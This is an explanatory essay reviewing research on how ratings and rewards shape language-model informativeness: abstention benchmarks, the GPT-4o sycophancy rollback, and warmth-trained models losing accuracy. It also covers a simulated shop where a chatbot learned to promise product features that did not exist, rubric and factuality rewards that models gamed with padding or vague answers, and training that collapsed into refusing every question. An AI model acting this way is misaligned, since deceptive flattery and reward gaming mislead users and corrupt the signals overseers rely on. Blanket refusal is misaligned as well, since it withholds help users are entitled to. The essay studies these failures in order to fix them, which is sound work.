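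In a second study, people who judged whether model answers were right often accepted wrong ones, even when the question was visibly hard. If raters behave the same way, they will reward made-up answers to hard questions more than vague ones.

### What each stage of training changes

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of preference training. It contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, have no known answer, or depend on personal taste.

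The team tested copies of Tülu 3 from each stage of its training. The model first imitated example answers, then learned from preference pairs, and finally trained on tasks where a program could check the result. On most kinds of question, the share on which the model rightly abstained tended to rise through the first two stages and fell after the last. But the model became worse at spotting questions with a missing detail, like the one about the dog, mostly during the imitation stage.

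So preference training was associated with more abstention here, whereas in the simulated shop it nearly eliminated admissions of ignorance. The two results are compatible if the effect on abstention depends on what the preference data rewards. The simulated customers rewarded good news. A different reward can greatly increase abstention, as when Amatya and colleagues' factuality training made a model refuse nearly every hard question.

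More abstention doesn't necessarily mean more honesty. Kirichenko and colleagues count an answer as abstaining if it expresses uncertainty, adds caveats or answers only part of the question. Both "It depends on many factors" and a clear statement that the dose depends on the dog's weight could count. But when the tested models did abstain, they were usually right to, which is some evidence that models don't commonly dodge questions they could answer by hedging openly. A fluent overview with no hedges wouldn't count as abstention.

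Training models to reason at length has mostly made them more definite. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy on mathematics and science questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Their written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. When a program checks answers, a lucky guess earns a reward and "I can't tell" usually doesn't, so training can push models towards definite answers even without human raters.

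A reply can be definite and still be empty. When Liang and colleagues asked models to reason before replying, most used fewer weasel words, but empty rhetoric increased, by about 21 points for GPT-4o-mini.

*AbstentionBench* can't estimate e, because it sorts unanswerable questions by why they are unanswerable and doesn't grade answerable ones by difficulty. It covers models up to the generation of GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. Abstention was almost the same in the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama, which is a reason not to assume that later models have solved the problem. There don't seem to be comparable measurements for 2026 models.

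### Flattering and warm models

The best-known case of user ratings changing a deployed chatbot concerns flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

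The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and that this reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model before its release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

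This shows that a company can release a model with a serious fault because users approve of it. It is much weaker evidence about vagueness, since bad advice can be quite specific, such as urging someone to quit their job tonight. OpenAI also changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. It gives no figures on how informative the replies were or whether they got worse as questions got harder.

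Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effects of warmth in a controlled experiment. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had a language model rewrite them in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the rewrites. The experiment used no ratings, so it shows what can happen when a model becomes warmer, but not whether raters' preferences would make a model warmer.

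The warm models answered factual and medical questions incorrectly more often than the original models, by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Three of the models were also trained on replies rewritten in a cold style, and their error rates stayed about the same or fell, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the increase in errors.

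The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877. They may have contained less information, but Ibrahim and colleagues didn't count claims. Adjusting for length left the rise in errors almost unchanged, at 7.0 points. In an example the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) published with the study, most models say the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack is a hoax, while a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response". That opening avoids contradicting the user, but an error score alone doesn't show whether a model avoided correcting the myth or endorsed it.

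The errors didn't clearly concentrate on hard questions either. They rose by 8.6 points on medical exam questions and 4.9 points on general trivia, but the largest relative increases were on the tasks where the original models made the fewest mistakes. The four tasks differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of difficulty.

### The comparison nobody has made

The missing case is an open-ended question that has a good but difficult answer, such as how to treat an unusual plant disease or why a minor war began. A model can respond to such a question with several fluent paragraphs that contain nothing false but aren't useful. Short-answer tests don't allow replies this long, and abstention tests would miss one that contained no hedges.

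Tülu 3 and similar open models would make the comparison fairly easy, since anyone can download the versions from just before and just after preference training. Researchers should measure each question's difficulty by something other than the model's own performance, such as how often people fail it or how little has been written about the subject. Otherwise, questions on which a model happened to do badly would count as hard, and part of any later change could be due to chance.

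If the number of claims per answer has a standard deviation of 5 and e is −1, a study would need about 800 answers in each of the four groups (easy and hard questions, before and after training) to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold. That number is manageable, and fewer would probably be enough if both versions of the model answered the same questions.

Researchers could also test the proposed cause by training two copies of one model on the same pairs of responses, labeled by different groups of raters. The first group would have time and sources to check each claim, while the second would judge at a glance. If the proposed account of how raters choose is right, the first copy should become vaguer or more cautious on hard questions, and the second should invent more.

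## Ratings and rewards that make information count

Giving raters the time and sources to check each claim would change which answers training rewards. Developers can also flip bad labels, add counterexamples or have raters score each quality separately. A more thorough change is to replace the rater's first impression with another measure, such as the outcome of the advice, the number of supported facts, or how well the answer matches a written list of what it should contain. Each of these has made models more useful or more informative in at least one experiment, but each can still reward some kind of empty answer.

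### Ratings that wait for the outcome

In the simulated shop, customers rated the chatbot before finding out whether they had bought the right product, and it learned to promise features that the products lacked. Liang and colleagues designed RLHS, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, to correct this. The simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy something and what to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the new television doesn't have an 8K screen. After seeing the outcome, the customer says which of two versions of the service was better, and the chatbot is trained on these judgments in the usual way. A sales pitch can still influence the purchase, but the customer now judges the service knowing how the product turned out, which the pitch can't change.

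Liang and colleagues tested the result with 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on delayed ratings. Participants rated the service out of 5 after making their decision, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. The purchase score is the same one used in the simulated shop, where buying nothing counts as 0.

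| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Purchase score | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Delayed ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so a company that collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the more useful one. Training on delayed ratings also helped outside shopping. On a hallucination benchmark where higher scores are better, the original model scored 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43, and the version trained on delayed ratings 0.50.

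Delayed ratings lower the score of a vague hint that leads to a bad purchase, but they are less effective against an evasive reply that leads to no purchase. In the study, people who bought nothing received no further information before rating again, so a customer who gives up on an unhelpful chatbot may never learn that one of the televisions was suitable. The method also requires a model to simulate the consequences of the advice. Liang and colleagues used it for shopping, restaurants and choosing courses, but it is hard to see what outcome would follow from an answer about why a minor war began.

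### Rewards for supported facts

For a question like that, a program can check the facts in the answer and reward the model for getting them right. The obvious reward is precision, but it teaches a model to say less. Suppose a model is 95% sure of one fact and 70% sure of a second. If it states only the first, its expected precision is 95%. Stating both lowers it to 82.5%, even though the reader would probably learn something from the second.

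*Learning to Reason for Factuality* shows this happening. The team, mostly from Meta, sampled ten answers to each prompt from a small Llama model, kept the most precise one, and trained the model to imitate it. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The team then switched to reinforcement learning with a reward that has three parts:

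reward = S / (S + N + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × W

S and N are again the numbers of supported and unsupported claims. The first term is roughly precision, the second rewards detail, and λ and μ set the weights. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. This comparison is meant to keep answers relevant. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, with μ = 0.1 wherever the reward includes relevance. GPT-4o made the comparisons in the last column.

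| What the reward includes | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

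In the second row, the model trained on the first term alone gave more supported facts than before, which seems to contradict the argument about precision. Amatya and colleagues point out that the extra 1 in the denominator implicitly rewards detail. An answer with one claim, which is true, scores 1/2, while an answer with nine claims, all true, scores 9/10.

Relevance mattered more than the explicit detail term. Without relevance, the model padded its answers with general truths. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version replied that he was an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law. The main model uses relevance and drops the detail term (λ = 0).

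Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce the gains when they retrained the model, but they used a tenth of the published amount of training, which is too little to refute the original result. Precision rose by 1 to 3 points and the number of supported claims fell slightly. They also found that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, so the relevance term had not prevented padding from being rewarded.

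Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if a checking model finds nothing in the answer that contradicts documents retrieved from the web and 0 otherwise. After this training, the average number of claims in biographies written by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the 'lost' claims were wrong. When they trained the same model on a VeriScore reward instead, it tended towards high-level, trivially true statements, and its win rate on a general test of answer quality fell from 54.7% to 42.2%. With the all-or-nothing reward, the win rate was 53.9%.

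But an empty answer contradicts nothing, so it also earns the full reward of 1. The model stayed informative because it was also penalized (β) for moving away from its starting point. Chen and colleagues found that with a weaker penalty, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers. Training therefore preserves information that the original model already provided, but doesn't reward adding more. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses a list of facts prepared for each question before training, along with a general quality score and a penalty for excessive length.

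### Checklists written for each prompt

A list prepared in advance can include more than facts. In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with its own weighted criteria. A language model marks which ones a response meets, and the reward is usually their share of the total weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important and optional ones, plus common pitfalls. For the question about yellowing basil, a rubric might give 5 points for naming a likely cause, 3 for a way to check it and 1 for brevity. The reply about overwatering would score 9 out of 9, and the reply that only sympathises would score 1, for brevity.

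This works only if the judge notices what is missing. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion required the response to ask where the patient lives. The response said only that guidelines differ between regions and gave no schedule, but the judge marked the criterion as met, an error that Fan and Yoon call "vacuous credit".

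To measure the problem, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever satisfied it, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general statements instead, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. The judges therefore gave credit surprisingly often after the required content was deleted, although GPT-5.5 may sometimes have left traces of it.

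In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked such errors during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. Every 25 steps, three stronger models checked the criteria for which it had newly gained credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a fifth of the mistaken awards, the response had only touched on the right topic. In another 18%, the judge had inferred a claim that the response never made. A vague answer would benefit most from these two kinds of error.

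Training on medical questions with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, produced answers that the three stronger models preferred to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for containing something, and less than 9% depended on verifying facts or leaving something out. These rubrics did push the model to make more claims, but much of what it added was padding or false. All the evaluators were language models, not patients or doctors.

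Rubrics can also improve style before substance. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), the largest gains were on criteria for style, phrasing and format, while the model still failed some criteria for content and facts.

Fan and Yoon have the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so if the judge gives the stent reply 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for content, the criterion earns at most 0.1. They also reward the model when a much smaller model can answer multiple-choice questions using only the response, which is close to measuring what a reader learns. For one 4-billion-parameter model, the smaller model's accuracy on medical conversations was 31.1% after ordinary rubric training and 34.9% after the full method. But that accuracy was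 part of the reward, and a baseline with a different training algorithm reached 34.6%, so the checks may have contributed little. Each result also comes from a single training run.

Other repairs change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random part of it at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes flawed criteria before training begins. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes instructions to write criteria that most responses won't quickly satisfy. Most replies about basil would soon satisfy "mentions watering," but "says how to tell whether the soil is too wet" might continue to distinguish between them.

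### Credit for "I don't know"

If specific content is rewarded, a model with nothing to say may make something up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary tests already encourage this, because a lucky guess earns a point and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for "I don't know". A later version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

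They propose telling the model in the prompt to answer only if it is more than t confident, and scoring it accordingly:

right answer = 1, "I don't know" = 0, wrong answer = −t / (1 − t)

The formula sets the penalty so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. The paper gives 2, which doesn't match its formula. Stating t in the prompt matters because a medical user and a quiz player want different thresholds, and a model can't satisfy both if it isn't told which one applies.

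Kalai and colleagues designed this rule for tests, but developers have used similar ones in training. The reward in *TruthRL* (2025) is 0 for abstaining and −1 for an invented answer. If a right answer earns 1, the model should answer when its confidence is above 50%. The reward in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so the model should guess whenever its confidence is above 10%.

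In practice, training may not respect these thresholds. A common algorithm has the model answer the same question several times and rewards each answer by its score minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the scores. Suppose seven answers are wrong and one is "I don't know". After the division, the abstention gets the same reward whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9. *KARL* (2026) found that mixtures of wrong answers and abstentions dominate the groups from which a model learns to abstain. The model can end up abstaining on every question, and then all the scores in a group are equal and learning stops. Groups that include a right answer push the model back toward answering, but hard questions produce few of them.

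Amatya and colleagues saw this collapse with a method that gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Every run that used the developers' published learning rate or skipped an initial stage of imitation ended with the model refusing every question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) treats such collapses as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. The paper's fix resembles an earlier method in which the model states its confidence and is rewarded both for answering correctly and for judging its confidence accurately.

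### Four answers to one question

The table shows scores for four possible answers to the question "Who designed the first Tay Bridge, and when did it collapse?" The "precision plus detail" score uses the first two terms of the formula above with λ = 0.1, and the abstention-aware rule uses t = 0.75.

| Answer | Supported claims / all claims | Precision alone | Precision plus detail | Abstention-aware |
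|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and specific: "Thomas Bouch designed it, and it collapsed in 1879." | 2 / 2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Vague: "It was a bridge in Scotland, and its story holds many lessons." | 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Honest: "I don't know." | 0 / 0 | 0, by convention | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and specific: "Benjamin Baker designed it, and it collapsed in 1889." | 0 / 2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Scoring answers on precision alone doesn't separate the correct answer from the vague one. Scoring detail as well puts the correct answer ahead, but it still ranks the vague answer above an honest admission of ignorance, which scores no better than a fabrication.

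The detail term also fails when the model is unsure. If it has a 40% chance of getting both facts right and otherwise gets both wrong, a specific answer scores 0.4 × 0.78, or about 0.31 on average, while the vague answer scores 0.57. The model would have to be at least 73% sure for the specific answer to score higher on average. A relevance bonus of 0.1 for the specific answer wouldn't change the ranking at 40%. So a reward for detail can still teach a model to be vague on hard questions.

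Under the abstention-aware rule, the same uncertain guess is worth 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, so the model should say it doesn't know. The vague answer scores 0 only because the grader treats it as a failure to answer. A grader that checks only for false statements would give it 1, and any model that wasn't certain would do best by being vague. The grader must therefore first check whether the response answers the question. A developer who prefers an honest "I don't know" to a vague reply could also deduct a fraction of a point from the vague one.

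Long answers need a further adjustment. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating any answer that contains a falsehood as an error, but acknowledge that it would be natural to consider degrees of error. If an answer makes 20 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the whole answer has only a 36% chance of being free of errors. That is below t = 0.75, so the model would score better by not answering. Scoring each claim separately avoids this, with 1 point for a true claim, 0 for an omitted one and −3 for a false one. The model then gains by including any claim that has more than a 75% chance of being true. The program would still have to discard trivial and irrelevant claims, or the model could collect points for them.

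### When the user wants comfort or brevity

A reward that counts facts would push a model to lecture users who want few facts or none. Someone who asks for the capital of France wants one fact, and someone whose dog died this morning may not want any. Criteria written for each prompt can avoid this. The rubric for the question about France can ask for the city and a short reply, while the rubric for the grieving user can ask for a kind acknowledgement and penalise unrequested advice. The template in *Rubrics as Rewards* adds a criterion about conciseness where brevity is valued.

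But that criterion is optional, a category the template reserves for "nice-to-have" qualities. If it carries 1 point out of 20, a model can ignore it and earn far more by mentioning extra facts. Mahmoud and colleagues measured a steep fall in conciseness, which shows how wordy a model can become when most of the weight rewards additions. Comfort, by contrast, is too easy to supply. A stock sentence of sympathy would satisfy "acknowledges the user's feelings" in any conversation, so a model could learn to attach one to every reply. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that boilerplate disclaimers can satisfy safety criteria in a similar way.

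The rubric's writer also has to guess from the prompt alone what the user wants. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and a model that answers about mobile phones. Similarly, someone who writes "My basil is dying" might want a remedy, or might be having a bad week and want comfort. A rubric that rewards the remedy will mark down the comforting reply in both cases. A model could ask which the user wants, but it would earn credit for asking only if the rubric's writer had thought of that.
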